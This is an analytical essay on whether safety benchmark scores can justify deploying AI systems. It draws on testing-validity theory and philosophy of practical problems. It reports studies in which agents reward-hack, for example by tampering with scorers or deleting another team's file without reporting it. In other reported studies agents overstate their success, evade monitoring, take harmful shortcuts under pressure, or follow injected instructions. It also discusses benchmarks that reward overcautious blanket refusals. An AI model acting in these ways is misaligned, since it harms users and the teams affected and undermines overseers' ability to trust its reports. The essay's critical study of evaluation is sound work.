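# Whether Safety Benchmarks Can Stand In for the Question "Is This AI System Safe to Deploy?"

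## How a test score becomes a decision to release a model

A company tests an AI model before releasing it, and the company, its customers and regulators rely largely on the results to judge whether the model is safe to use. Most tests produce a number, and people need an argument to get from that number to a decision to release the model, release it with conditions, or not release it.

The most familiar kind of test is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), Freiesleben and Zezulka trace the practice to the late 1980s. DARPA, the American defence research agency, had funded machine translation and computer vision research that promised a great deal, but it could not easily tell whether the research had made progress. It began to set narrow problems with public data and grade entrants on examples they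 had not seen. MNIST, a well-known later benchmark, consists of small grey images of handwritten digits. A program's score is the share of digits it identifies correctly, and current methods reach about 99.87%.

Safety benchmarks use this form to measure something much less definite. Their writers devise situations in which a model could do something harmful and count how often it does. These counts already matter in law. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measurement to Meaning* that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act lists benchmarks among the indicators for deciding which models pose a systemic risk. The developers of those models take on heavier duties.

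Developers seldom rely on one benchmark. They run an evaluation suite, a collection of benchmarks, adversarial tests and expert assessments. The adversarial part goes by the name of red teaming, which means deliberate attempts to provoke failures. A red-teamer who gets a refusal can change tactics and try again, whereas the items of a benchmark stay fixed. Developers then publish many of the results in a system card, a document that accompanies a model and describes how they tested it. The cards for GPT-6.2, which OpenAI released in November 2026, cover whether agents get round explicit denials, hide obstacles from the user, destroy or expose data, and carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. (An agent is a model that acts through tools, for instance by running commands or editing files.)

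Some of these tests measure capability, or what a model can do, such as whether it has enough information to help someone make a chemical weapon. Others measure propensity, or what a model tends to do when it has several options. *Crumbling Under Pressure* (Sehwag and Siegel, 2025) describes PropensityBench, in which researchers gave agents a safe method that kept failing and a harmful shortcut that worked, then counted how often the agents took the shortcut. A third group tests safeguards, the refusals and filters meant to stop people from misusing a capable model.

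A good result on one kind of safety test does not imply a good result on the others. A model that behaves well when no one is attacking it may still follow an attacker's instructions. A model with dangerous knowledge may be acceptable to release if strong safeguards are in place.

### The Frontier Hazard Tracker

People in the industry openly treat benchmark scores as grounds for deploying a model. On 1 December 2026, Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh security company founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how leading models perform on 17 benchmarks. The company also runs public red-teaming competitions and writes benchmarks. In its announcement, Gray Swan (2026) stated that it pays for the public tests itself and keeps editorial control, though it also carries out private evaluations for AI developers. In the same announcement,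 a manager at Nvidia, Gray Swan's partner on 12 of the benchmarks, said that rigorous benchmarking gives companies the evidence to "deploy with confidence".

One of the benchmarks measures reward hacking, a term from reinforcement learning, in which a model is trained by rewarding success. NIST, the American standards institute, uses the term for models that settle on unintended solutions which still earn a high reward. Gray Swan counts how often agents cheat in this way on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test with 25 scenarios in 11 environments, in which Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted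 a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

On the tracker's reward-hacking test, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 models in 8.0% to 19.5%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The order changes on the tracker's test of indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides malicious instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. iAfrica reports that two of Google's newer models did best on that test. Attackers who had 15 tries compromised Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5%.

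Gemini 3.8 Flash's cheating rate is 62 percentage points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's, which is good reason to choose GPT-6.2 Astra to look after a shared build system, other things being equal. Comparing the two models this way is easier than deciding whether GPT-6.2 Astra is safe to deploy as an agent.

### From 0.8% to "safe to deploy"

Suppose a company wants to give GPT-6.2 Astra access to its code, files and email, and a manager cites the 0.8% as the reason this is safe. That reason is good only if six steps are sound: defining safety, choosing test items that fit the definition, scoring the runs, generalising from those items to similar ones, extrapolating to real use, and making the decision. Michael Kane, a theorist of educational testing, analysed exam scores using much the same steps: scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision.

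The 0.8% figure is relevant if "safe" means "seldom cheats on its tasks", but most companies would want more from an agent with access to email, such as resistance to attackers and care with customer data. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's view that models often learn to cheat in training, when they pass a check without doing the task, and that cheating when little is at stake points to worse behaviour when the stakes are high. Faisal cites research that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that had learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour. These are reasons to treat a high cheating rate as a sign of danger, but the manager needs separate evidence that a model which rarely cheats is unlikely to do other serious harm.

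Gray Swan's researchers write the test scenarios and keep them private so that they stay out of training data. This removes one source of error in the score, but it also prevents outsiders from reading the full set and judging whether it covers the work they have in mind for the model.

Scoring errors matter far more when a model's cheating rate is low. If the scoring missed cheating in one run out of every hundred, GPT-6.2 Astra's true rate would be 1.8%, more than twice the published rate, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's would rise from 62.8% to 63.8%, a difference too small to matter. Scoring also requires judgement. In the case of the shared build files, someone had to decide that the deletion was cheating and not a mistake.

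Generalising to similar items is partly a matter of statistics. The published score is an average over scenarios,

R̂ = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r₂₅) / 25,

where each r is the share of runs in one scenario in which the agent cheated. What the company wants is R, the rate to expect on a new scenario of the same sort. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions under which an average of this kind can stand in for the expected value. The items must be independent of the model, so that nobody has trained it on them; they must be independent random draws from a single population; and there must be enough of them. Keeping the items private helps with the first condition. The second does not hold, since people wrote the scenarios and there is no list of all agent tasks from which to draw. As for the third, Faisal gives the uncertainty interval for Claude Opus 5.5 as 1.2% to 7.8% around its score of 4.1%,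 which is wide enough to leave the order among the leading models in some doubt.

The average can also hide large differences between scenarios. A mean cheating rate of 0.8% over 25 scenarios could come from a model that cheats 0.8% of the time in every scenario, or from one that cheats 20% of the time in one scenario and never in the other 24. A company whose daily work resembles that one scenario would want to know which model it was getting.

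*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) provides some direct evidence on how far low rates carry over to related items. It tested 13 frontier models on multi-step tasks that offered natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or working out the answer from nearby metadata. Models with cheating rates near zero on the standard tasks cheated more on harder variants. Thaman suggests that training suppresses cheating only while an honest solution remains within reach. GPT-6.2 Astra came out half a year later and may well do better, but the finding is a reason to ask how hard Gray Swan's 25 scenarios are for it.

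Real use differs from a test because users press for results, tools break, and harmful options are seldom labeled as harmful. In PropensityBench, OpenAI's o3 made unsafe choices 2.2% of the time without pressure, the lowest rate of any model tested. Its rate rose to 10.5% under maximum pressure, and to 40.3% when the harmful tool also had an innocent name. o3 is now an old model, and its results can't be used to predict GPT-6.2 Astra's, but they show that a model that makes unsafe choices about 2% of the time in calm conditions can make them nearly twenty times as often in others.

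Even a perfect forecast of how often an agent will cheat would not settle whether to release it. That decision also depends on what the agent could damage, who would notice, what the company would use instead, and how much harm the people affected should have to accept. Gray Swan, as quoted by TechRadar, says the rate should be "very close to 0%" because agents get many chances to cheat every day. Running the benchmark again will not show whether 0.8% is close enough, so someone has to choose a threshold.

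### Validity

Psychologists and educational testers have studied this kind of inference for most of a century, and they call its soundness validity. Salaudeen and colleagues take their definition from the professional standards for testing, which define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of test scores for a proposed use. By this definition, validity is a property of a particular conclusion drawn from the reward-hacking benchmark's scores, not of the benchmark itself.

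In 1955 the American psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl dealt with tests of constructs, which are properties that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence. An agent's honesty or safety is a construct, so the evidence for it has to be indirect, even though the share of Gray Swan's runs in which the agent cheats can be measured directly. Cronbach and Meehl saw gathering such evidence as an ongoing process with no final checklist. In the 1990s Samuel Messick extended the assessment of a test to include the consequences of using it. Freiesleben and Zezulka credit Messick with a procedure that is now standard: stating the conclusion exactly, listing the conditions it needs, collecting evidence for and against each, and then cutting the conclusion back to what the evidence supports.

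Kane treated validation as the building of an argument. Freiesleben and Zezulka put the structure in a line of logic,

M ∧ A → I,

where M is the measurement, A the set of further assumptions, and I the conclusion. Here M is the 0.8%, I is "safe to deploy as an agent", and A holds everything that the six steps require. If an assumption in A turns out false, I loses its support. It does not become false: GPT-6.2 Astra might be perfectly safe for reasons that have nothing to do with the score.

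Denny Borsboom and colleagues argued in 2004, contrary to the argument-based account, that validity belongs to the test itself, and that a test is valid if the property it is meant to measure causes the scores to differ. Their view has the advantage of separating a factual question from questions of use. For release decisions, though, the argument-based account is more useful, because different people draw different conclusions from the same score. Reuel's *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?* gives an example from GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry on which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 87%. A developer may take the score to show graduate-level reasoning, a scientist may infer that the model can write a research paper, and a pupil may infer that it can do school homework. Some of these conclusions go much further beyond the evidence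 than others.

Testers distinguish several forms of validity, four of which bear directly on the 0.8%. Content validity is whether the 25 scenarios cover the important ways an agent at work could cheat. Criterion validity is whether the result agrees with a measure people already have good reason to trust, so a model with a low rate on Gray Swan's test should also do well on that measure. Predictive validity, which Salaudeen and colleagues class as a form of criterion validity, is whether the result forecasts a later outcome, here how often GPT-6.2 Astra cheats after release. External validity is whether the result holds in other settings, with other tools, longer tasks or less patient users.

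Evidence for the middle two is scarce. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that all five models cheated in the UK AI Security Institute's own test, which used cybersecurity tasks. That was in July, before GPT-6.2 Astra existed, so the result cannot confirm or contradict that model's score. For outcomes in use, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of overstating success and of evading monitoring, each in about 2% of sessions. Checking predictive validity would require counts like these for the models on Gray Swan's list, to compare with their scores.

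### Where people disagree

Reuel is among those who think better tests can close much of the gap. Reuel thinks current benchmarks are broken but that the field knows how to start fixing them. Reuel's group drew up 46 good practices for benchmark design, scored popular benchmarks against them, and found that almost none let a reader tell a real difference from noise. Salaudeen and colleagues add that a benchmark that can't support a broad conclusion may still support a narrower one, so a failure of validity is often a reason to claim less and seldom a reason to discard the score.

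Others doubt that any test could show that a system is safe to deploy. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that Raji and colleagues argued in 2021 that a benchmark can faithfully represent only a well-specified task. Translating German sentences may be such a task, or can become one, but being safe to deploy may not be. This is particularly so if safety is, in the philosopher of science Jerome Ravetz's terms, a problem of serving a human purpose rather than performing a function that someone has already specified.

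OpenAI's researchers expect less of tests. They call evaluations proxies for what they want to know, because they cannot test a model in every situation it might meet. They write that decisions about training and deployment draw on far more than benchmark scores, including observations from training and internal use, controlled experiments and adversarial testing. On this view, no single score has to justify a release, but someone still has to decide how to weigh the evidence together and how much is enough.

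The dispute is mostly about the first of the six steps. Almost no one objects to better test items, cleaner scoring and closer checks against real use, all of which would strengthen the middle steps. But these improvements support the conclusion "safe to deploy" only to the extent that people can first say what they mean by it.

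## Practical problems and technical problems

Whether "safe to deploy" can be a well-specified task depends on whether it is a technical or a practical problem, a distinction from the philosophy of science. Ravetz (1971) gave each kind of problem its own chapter in *Scientific Knowledge and Its Social Problems*, written when research was becoming more expensive and more dependent on the state. The University of Oxford describes the book as a foundational text in the social studies of science.

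Solving a technical problem means performing a function that someone has already specified, while solving a practical problem means serving a human purpose. Suppose a village is short of water. Building a pump that lifts 20 litres a minute from a well 30 metres deep is a technical problem, and an engineer has solved it once the pump does that. Making sure everyone in the village has enough clean water is a practical problem. A working pump may help, but it will not be enough if the water is dirty or the landowner charges for access.

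The two problems also have different judges. Anyone with a bucket and a watch can measure the pump's flow rate, but only the villagers can say whether they have enough water, because they know what they need it for. They may disagree with each other or change their minds once the pump is running.

People easily confuse function with purpose, since either can answer what a thing is for. Majone (1976) writes in *Scientific and Social Aspects of Systems Analysis* that Ravetz borrowed from Aristotle's analysis of craft work. Majone explains that Aristotle's "final cause" covers both the function of an object and the purpose of the activity that produces it.

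"Should we release this system to these people?" is a practical problem, while "Does it refuse at least 95% of these prompts?" is a technical one. This comparison and the AI examples that follow are this report's own applications of ideas from Ravetz, Majone and the planners and policy theorists who worked on similar lines between 1971 and 1993. Those writers discussed cities, pollution and government programmes, but not the release of AI models.

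### How a technical question replaces a practical one

Ravetz observed that people, above all in the United States, had come to assume that every problem would yield to the appropriate science, personal and social problems included. Anyone who assumes this will look for a version of the problem that science can answer. Suppose a school district is considering an AI homework assistant for its 13-year-olds. The question might change like this:

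1. The district asks whether it should give these pupils this assistant.
2. That is a large question, so the staff narrow it to whether the assistant would harm the pupils.
3. They have heard of chatbots giving teenagers dangerous instructions, so they ask whether the assistant refuses dangerous requests.
4. A contractor writes 1,000 such requests, and the district sets a pass mark of 95%.

Anyone with access to the model can answer the last question in an afternoon. Each step towards it was reasonable, but each left something out. When the staff moved from the first question to the second, they stopped considering what pupils might gain and what pupils would use if the district said no, which could well be another chatbot with fewer safeguards. They then left out every harm that does not begin with a dangerous request, such as an assistant doing so much of the homework that pupils stop learning.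 Finally, they left out the dangerous requests that the contractor did not think of.

An assistant that refused every request, including requests for help with fractions, would score 100% on the benchmark. If a pupil asks how to hurt themselves and gets a one-line refusal, the contractor records a success, though a school counsellor would probably consider that response a failure.

The district has also gained a result that others can check. Two laboratories can run the same 1,000 prompts under the same settings and get nearly the same rate. If they don't, they can look for the reason, whereas two committees may disagree about whether the assistant is right for these pupils without either having made a mistake. The district can also test five assistants on the same prompts and compare them, which would be very hard to do fairly by discussion alone.

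The other gain is accountability. A district that says it "carefully considered" an assistant has committed itself to almost nothing. If it publishes the 95% pass mark before testing and then buys an assistant that scored 93%, parents can point to the broken promise. But this accountability covers only the pass mark. The contractor answers for the number, the district can say it relied on the contractor, and nobody may end up answering for the decision to give the assistant to the pupils.

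Having a tool can also lead people toward the technical question. Majone describes an ailment of systems analysts called "new toolism", in which they acquire a new technique and then look for a problem it might apply to. A contractor who already owns a refusal benchmark has a reason to tell the district that its problem is about refusals.

### Wicked problems

Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, reached a similar distinction from design and city planning. They asked why the professions that had paved the streets and piped clean water into nearly every building were doing so badly with poverty and crime. Part of their answer was that people had largely agreed on what the earlier problems were. They called problems with a clear goal and a clear solution "tame", such as solving an equation or forcing checkmate in five moves. They called the others "wicked",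 meaning tricky or vicious (as in "vicious circle"), not evil.

The first of the ten properties they listed is that a wicked problem has no definitive formulation. Poverty might come from a weak economy, a lack of skills or poor health, and each diagnosis points to a remedy. Someone who traces it to a lack of skills has more or less decided to work on education. The school district faces the same difficulty. Better refusals will help if the danger is that the assistant gives out harmful information, but they will do little if the danger is that lonely pupils come to depend on it for company. Anyone who picks a refusal benchmark has therefore already assumed that the danger is harmful information.

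Rittel and Webber made the point most sharply about optimisation, the branch of mathematics that finds the best option by a given measure. In its simplest form the task is to

maximise f(x) over all x in X,

where X is the set of permitted options and f the measure of performance. They thought that setting up X and f was "the wicked part of the problem", and very likely more essential than the search for the best x. For the district, X might be five assistants and f the refusal rate. The calculation then takes no thought at all. But X leaves out having no assistant, or having one that pupils use only in class with a teacher present, and no result of the calculation will reveal that.

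A wicked problem also has no stopping rule and no ultimate test. Unlike a chess player, who knows when the game is over, a planner stops when time, money or patience runs out. There is no ultimate test because a plan's consequences go on for years, and late ones can outweigh early ones. An experimental curriculum, one of Rittel and Webber's examples, affects pupils into adult life, and a homework assistant presumably would too.

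Taken alone, the argument from endless consequences would also rule out load tests on bridges. A bridge has endless consequences for trade, house prices and the river, yet engineers still test how much weight it will bear. The test is useful because nearly everyone agrees that a bridge must not fall down, but it doesn't help people who are arguing about whether to build the bridge at all. Disagreement about what people want is therefore the main limit on a test, and the length of the causal chain matters less.

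Another of the ten properties only partly fits AI. Rittel and Webber held that every attempt at a wicked problem counts, because nobody can build a freeway to see how it works and then easily correct it. A developer that runs a model on its own computers has some room for trial and error, since it can offer the model to a few thousand people first and withdraw it if things go badly. But withdrawing a model does not undo harm already done, and a developer cannot take a model back once the public has downloaded its weights (the numbers that make it work). Rittel and Webber called their own contrast between tame and wicked problems a cartoon, and it is probably best to treat their properties as questions to ask about each release.

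Their discussion of crime shows how a technical measure can help keep a failing policy in place. Suppose a city hires more police, and in the following years arrests rise and offences rise too, though slightly more slowly than the national economy grows. Supporters of the policy can point to the arrests, or say that crime would have risen even faster without the extra officers. A developer could be in a similar position if its model's refusal rate rose after retraining while reports of harm also rose, perhaps because more people were using it. The higher refusal rate would be evidence that the model had changed, as the arrests are evidence that policing has changed, but neither would show that people were safer.

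Rittel and Webber thought it morally objectionable to treat a wicked problem as tame, or to tame it too early. They recommended planning by argument, in which participants criticise each other's judgements and gradually form a picture of the problem and its solution. In *Problem Structuring in Public Policy Analysis*, Dunn is more optimistic about method and presents systematic procedures for structuring and solving ill-defined and wicked problems. The two positions are compatible if the structuring is done openly and people can revise it later. A published benchmark can be part of that process if its users treat the measure as a proposal.

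### Uncertainty, stakes and who judges the evidence

Some releases are harder to judge than others. A spelling corrector raises few of the difficulties that a homework assistant does, and a sharp division between tame and wicked problems leaves little room for cases in between. *Science for the Post-Normal Age* (Funtowicz and Ravetz, 1993) offers a scheme with degrees, designed for policy on risk and the environment. It places problems on two axes, one for how uncertain the system is and one for how much is at stake in the decision, including the values people bring to it.

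Where both are low, they call the work applied science. The results have a straightforward external function, and standard routines can manage the uncertainty. They add that the information then goes into a larger enterprise of no concern to the researcher on the job. Running 1,000 prompts through a model and counting the refusals is work of this kind.

Professional consultancy, the work of doctors, architects and senior engineers, lies further out on the diagram. A consultant serves a client whose purposes don't reduce to a perfectly defined goal, and has to judge how far to trust the available theories and data. Competent people can differ in this kind of work. Funtowicz and Ravetz remark that nobody expects two architects to produce identical designs from one brief, or two safety engineers to reach the same conclusions about the hazards of a complex installation. By the same reasoning,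 two teams of expert red-teamers can disagree about a model without either having done poor work.

Post-normal science lies beyond this. The name plays on Thomas Kuhn's "normal science", the routine puzzle-solving between scientific revolutions. Funtowicz and Ravetz say that in its typical issues, facts are uncertain, values are in dispute, stakes are high and decisions are urgent. Either high uncertainty or high stakes can be enough to put an issue in this zone. The release of a very capable general-purpose model seems to belong there, though its urgency differs from that of rising sea levels, an example Funtowicz and Ravetz use. The deadline for dealing with sea levels depends on how fast the water rises, whereas a developer usually sets its own release date and can often wait for better evidence at a commercial cost.

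Routine tests still have a role in this scheme. On the diagram, applied science lies inside consultancy, and both lie inside post-normal science. Laboratory work continues as before, but a wider community sets the problems and evaluates the solutions. This supports the view that a benchmark score is one piece of evidence among several, and adds that the wider community should weigh that evidence.

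Funtowicz and Ravetz call this wider community the extended peer community, and it includes everyone with a stake in the issue. Its members vote on the final decision and also help judge the quality of the evidence, much as scientists do when they review a paper. One reason to include them is that they notice things experts miss. For example, local residents were the first to identify the pattern of symptoms in what doctors later named Lyme disease. Funtowicz and Ravetz also point out that a measurement of a poison averaged over a population may be good enough for general regulation but still hide dangerous peaks, or harm to especially susceptible people.

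For the homework assistant, the extended peer community would include pupils, parents, teachers and counsellors. They might tell the contractor that a pupil in trouble rarely asks for dangerous instructions outright and is more likely to drop hints over several evenings. This criticism of the evidence would be more useful than a general statement that parents are worried.

One objection is that such people lack theoretical knowledge and have interests of their own. Funtowicz and Ravetz reply that experts lack practical knowledge and have biases too, which they are less likely to notice. This is a good reason to listen to both groups, but it doesn't settle what to do when they disagree. It is also impossible to assemble everyone with a stake in a model used in a hundred countries, the way a district can assemble its parents and teachers, and whoever chooses their representatives will have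 a good deal of power over the result.

Secrecy makes a benchmark's quality even harder to check. Funtowicz and Ravetz note that applied research often belongs to the business or agency that paid for it, and that checking its quality can turn into a struggle over confidentiality. Private test items such as Gray Swan's create this difficulty even when the motive is good. Having a small panel of affected people read the items in confidence might be a workable compromise, though the public would have to trust the panel.

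Some disagreements would remain even if everyone saw the same evidence. Funtowicz and Ravetz give the example of an industrial process that regulators may presume safe until proven dangerous, or dangerous until proven safe. The same 95% benchmark score could be enough to release a model under the first rule and far too low under the second.

### Majone's objection

Giandomenico Majone, who wrote the 1976 paper for the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, drew heavily on Ravetz but disagreed with him about practical problems, which Majone called policy problems. Ravetz had given four characteristics of a scientific problem: much of the work lies in formulating the question, the question changes as the work goes on, no simple rule separates correct answers from incorrect ones, and there may be no answer. Majone argued that policy problems have all four. As evidence,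 he quoted the systems analyst E. S. Quade, who wrote that the typical first problem in systems analysis is to find out what the problem is. Majone granted that scientists and policy analysts differ in how much time they have and how well they can test their results, but he considered these differences in circumstances and thought the two kinds of problem were essentially alike.

If Majone is right, nobody can dismiss scientific evidence about a model just because releasing it is a policy question. Scientists still learn things even though their questions also shift and their answers are also uncertain.

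The objection does much less to defend benchmarks, however, because Majone was comparing policy problems with scientific ones. Getting a system to refuse 95% of a list of prompts is a technical problem, and it has none of the four characteristics. The contractor has already formulated the question, the list stays the same throughout, the pass mark separates success from failure, and the test is certain to produce an answer. Majone's criteria therefore do not undermine the distinction between practical and technical problems.

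In a footnote, Majone quotes Ravetz as saying that the objects of "practical or technical problems," unlike those of science, do not change their nature in the course of the work. Majone expected any experienced analyst to reject this as a description of policy, and it seems to fail for the homework assistant. What "harm to pupils" means will change as pupils find new uses for the assistant, while the 1,000 prompts will stay the same. Ravetz therefore seems to have been wrong to group practical problems with technical ones here, since this is a further difference between them.

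Majone also says that concepts such as poverty, health and crime acquire an operational meaning only through statistical indices or legal definitions, which are necessarily arbitrary. If he is right, nobody can work on a practical problem for long without specifying something, and critics cannot fault a benchmark merely for replacing a vague purpose with a definite measure. They have to show that the particular measure is a bad one, or that people have forgotten that somebody chose it.

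Majone quoted the mathematician Jacob Schwartz, who warned that a mathematician given an ill-defined situation will first make it well defined, appropriately or not, and may then persuade others to take the resulting assumptions literally. Majone also distinguished facts, which one presents to any competent expert, from evidence, which one offers to a particular audience to convince it that a proposal is reasonable. Mathematical presentation tends to blur the difference. It is a fact that a model refused 950 of 1,000 prompts, but when the seller quotes that result to the school district as a reason to buy, it becomes evidence, and the district should ask how well it fits the purpose.

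A year later, Majone (1977) came closer to Ravetz in *Technology assessment and policy analysis*. Majone now wrote that assessing a technology involves questions that science in principle cannot answer, and that a technology's effect depends on the institutions where people use it. The same homework assistant could be fairly harmless in a school where teachers read the conversations and much less so in one where nobody does, but a test of the model alone would give it the same score in both schools.

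### When a specified function is enough

Engineers routinely replace practical problems with technical ones by specifying a function that serves a human purpose. This usually works, so the replacement is not a mistake in itself. For example, the purpose of a household fuse is to stop wires from overheating and starting fires, and its function is to melt when the current stays above a certain level. People can fit one without consulting an extended peer community.

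This works for several reasons. Everyone in the house wants to avoid a fire, so nobody disputes the purpose. The physics linking function to purpose is well understood and the same in every house. Conditions of use vary little, because manufacturers make wire in standard thicknesses. If houses kept burning down despite the fuses, investigators would find out, and the people who write the standards could change them.

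Even here, someone has to judge whether the specification fits the case. An electrician who opens a wall and finds old, thin wiring knows that the usual fuse may let through too much current. Funtowicz and Ravetz place engineering on the border between applied science and consultancy because most of the work is routine, but "engineering judgment" is a familiar part of it.

For some AI systems, solving a technical problem comes close to solving the practical one. Suppose a company does not want an agent to alter its payroll records. An engineer can deny the agent's account write access to the payroll database, then test that every attempt to write fails. This serves the company's purpose directly, because the agent cannot change records it cannot write to. The agent could still send a clerk a mistaken request to change someone's salary, but the company can see that gap and deal with it separately,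 for example by requiring a second person to approve changes.

A 95% refusal rate compares poorly with the fuse in almost every respect. No well-understood theory connects refusals on a list of prompts to the welfare of pupils. Even in medicine, where far more is known about the subject, quick measurements can mislead doctors about how patients will fare. Conditions of use vary with the pupil, the hour and the school. Failures may also go unnoticed, because a pupil who gets bad advice in private may never tell anyone, and then nobody will know that the specification needs changing.

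Better research could improve on all of these, but agreeing on the purpose is a separate problem. The district could probably write a good specification now for keeping pupils' names out of other companies' databases, because hardly anyone would dispute the aim. It could not yet write one for "safe for a 13-year-old", because some parents would want the assistant to answer frank questions about sex or drugs and others would consider the same answers harmful.

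## Saying what "safe" means

A contractor testing the homework assistant has to mark each reply as a pass or a fail, even if parents never settle their disagreement about frank answers. In *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), Anthropic writes that a safety evaluation tests whether the model did the right thing with a specific input. Scoring that requires first deciding what the right thing is. Anthropic also writes that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of evaluations someone built. Whoever wrote the marking rules has therefore decided much of what "safer" means.

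### Deliberating about ends

Two twentieth-century philosophers, Aurel Kolnai and David Wiggins, argued that we deliberate about ends as well as means. They were rejecting a picture drawn from Aristotle, who wrote that we deliberate only about means, as a doctor considers how to heal a patient and not whether to. On a simple reading of Aristotle, the school district already has its end, safe pupils, and only has to find out what will produce it. In *Deliberation Is of Ends*, Kolnai argued that choosing between means already involves weighing ends, since each means affects other things a person cares about. In *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, Wiggins pointed out that people often start with only a vague description of what they want, such as an interesting holiday. They have to work out what would count as one before they can book anything, and knowing more about trains won't help them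 do that.

Henry Richardson developed this idea into a full theory in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994). Its central notion is specification, which means making a vague end definite enough to act on. Richardson had argued in a 1990 article on moral norms that a specification must add detail about what, when, how or to whom, and that anything satisfying it must also satisfy the original. Suppose the district wants the assistant to respond well to a pupil in distress. "Withhold dangerous instructions and help the pupil reach the school counsellor" is a plausible specification of that end. "Refuse" isn't one, because an assistant can refuse and still respond badly, so a refusal rate is at most a proxy for what the district wants.

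An end can be specified in many ways. Richardson's dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, proposes that people choose the specification that fits best with all their other ends, and that trained perception helps them notice which ends a situation affects. The district also wants pupils to learn, have some privacy and confide in adults. A rule that the assistant must report every gloomy remark to parents might protect a few pupils, but it fits badly with these other aims, and pupils would probably stop making such remarks to it.

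Eugene Garver's review of *Practical Reasoning About Final Ends* describes three obstacles that Richardson tried to remove. The first is the belief that ends are what we deliberate from, so we can't deliberate about them. Garver gives the example of someone who sets out to become a doctor, learns what the work is like, and comes to prefer law. The second is that ends have no common measure, which seems to make any choice among them arbitrary. The third is that justification has to stop at some ultimate end. Richardson answers that argument has no fixed stopping place and that the person deliberating decides when to stop.

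That answer works better for one person than for an AI release. Whether a definition fits depends on whose ends it has to fit, and if a developer's ends include releasing its model before a competitor does, a narrow definition of safety may fit them very well. Garver makes a related complaint about Richardson, who treats the obstacles as inventions of philosophers and concedes that interest and vice are harder to remove, but doesn't examine how the two kinds of obstacle are connected.

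### The case for a single measure

The main alternative is to choose one measure of value and maximise it. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick held that rational choice requires a common measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003) summarises a later version by R. M. Hare, in which an ideal moral reasoner, whom Hare called an archangel, would take in everyone's preferences and maximise their satisfaction as a prudent person does with their own.

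The best argument for this approach is that people who refuse to set an exchange rate between two things they value still trade one for the other, often inconsistently. Suppose a developer adopts a filter that prevents one serious injury for every 10,000 harmless questions it wrongly blocks, and rejects another that would prevent one for every 1,000. By swapping the two, the developer could prevent the same number of injuries and answer 9,000 more harmless questions for each injury prevented. Nobody who cares about both injuries and answers could object to the swap, and a developer that had written down an exchange rate would have noticed that it was available. Publishing the rate would also make the developer accountable for it, as a published pass mark does for the school district.

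This is a strong argument for consistency, but someone still has to decide how many blocked questions an injury is worth, and whether a blocked question from a frightened parent counts the same as one from a bored teenager. Those decisions are specifications too. Garver quotes Richardson's reply to Sidgwick that a judgement can be very firm without being very general, and that the most concrete judgements "are among the firmest". People are surer that a chatbot shouldn't help a suicidal child find a method than of any theory of value, and most would give up a theory that implied otherwise.

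An instrumentalist could accept all this and still deny that anyone has reasoned about ends. *Instrumentalism* (Fehige 2001) defines the doctrine as the view that our choice of means can be more or less rational but our ends can't. Fehige holds that people care, roughly, about whatever would please them if they pictured it fully. A manager who pictures a desperate user getting a one-line refusal will not be pleased, so on this account a high refusal rate was only ever a bad means to the manager's end. Both descriptions lead the manager to drop the refusal rate, so it makes little difference to test design which one is right. The difference matters when two people have pictured everything fully and still want different things. An instrumentalist can't criticize either person's ends any further, whereas Richardson thinks there may be more to discuss.

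### Acceptable risk

In *Of Acceptable Risk* (1976), William Lowrance defined a thing as safe if people judge its risks acceptable. He treated risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. Risk can be measured empirically, but judging whether it is acceptable depends on personal and social values. Two committees can therefore accept the same measurements and still disagree about safety. A system can also stop being safe without changing, for instance when a less risky alternative comes on the market.

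Taken literally, the definition makes safety depend too much on opinion. From the 1920s to the 1950s, many shoe shops X-rayed children's feet to check the fit, and parents accepted it because they didn't know what the radiation could do. It would be odd to say the machines were safe until people found out. A better definition is that a thing is safe if people who understood its risks would have good reason to accept them. This keeps Lowrance's separation of measurement from judgement, but allows the judgement to be wrong.

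"Acceptable" is also incomplete until someone says to whom. Anthropic's *Our approach to understanding and addressing AI harms* lists factors the company considers, including a harm's likelihood, scale and duration, and which populations it affects. A researcher can estimate how likely a harm is and how long it lasts, but deciding how much it should matter that the harm falls on teenagers rather than adults requires a value judgment. The people who make that judgment are often not the people a mistake would harm.

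The comparison matters as well. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) want safety research to measure harmful capability uplift, the increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. In symbols,

U = P(harm with the model) − P(harm with existing tools).

If 3% of people in a trial complete a dangerous task with a model and 2.5% complete it with a search engine, U is half a percentage point, which is much more informative than the 3% alone. But the result depends on what counts as an existing tool. If developers compare their models with competitors' chatbots, they could all report zero uplift even though chatbots as a group made the task far easier. Uplift also leaves out the good that a cautious model fails to do. If a model refuses to talk to someone who is thinking of suicide at three in the morning, that person might talk to a friend, call a helpline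 or talk to nobody, and the harm from the refusal is different in each case.

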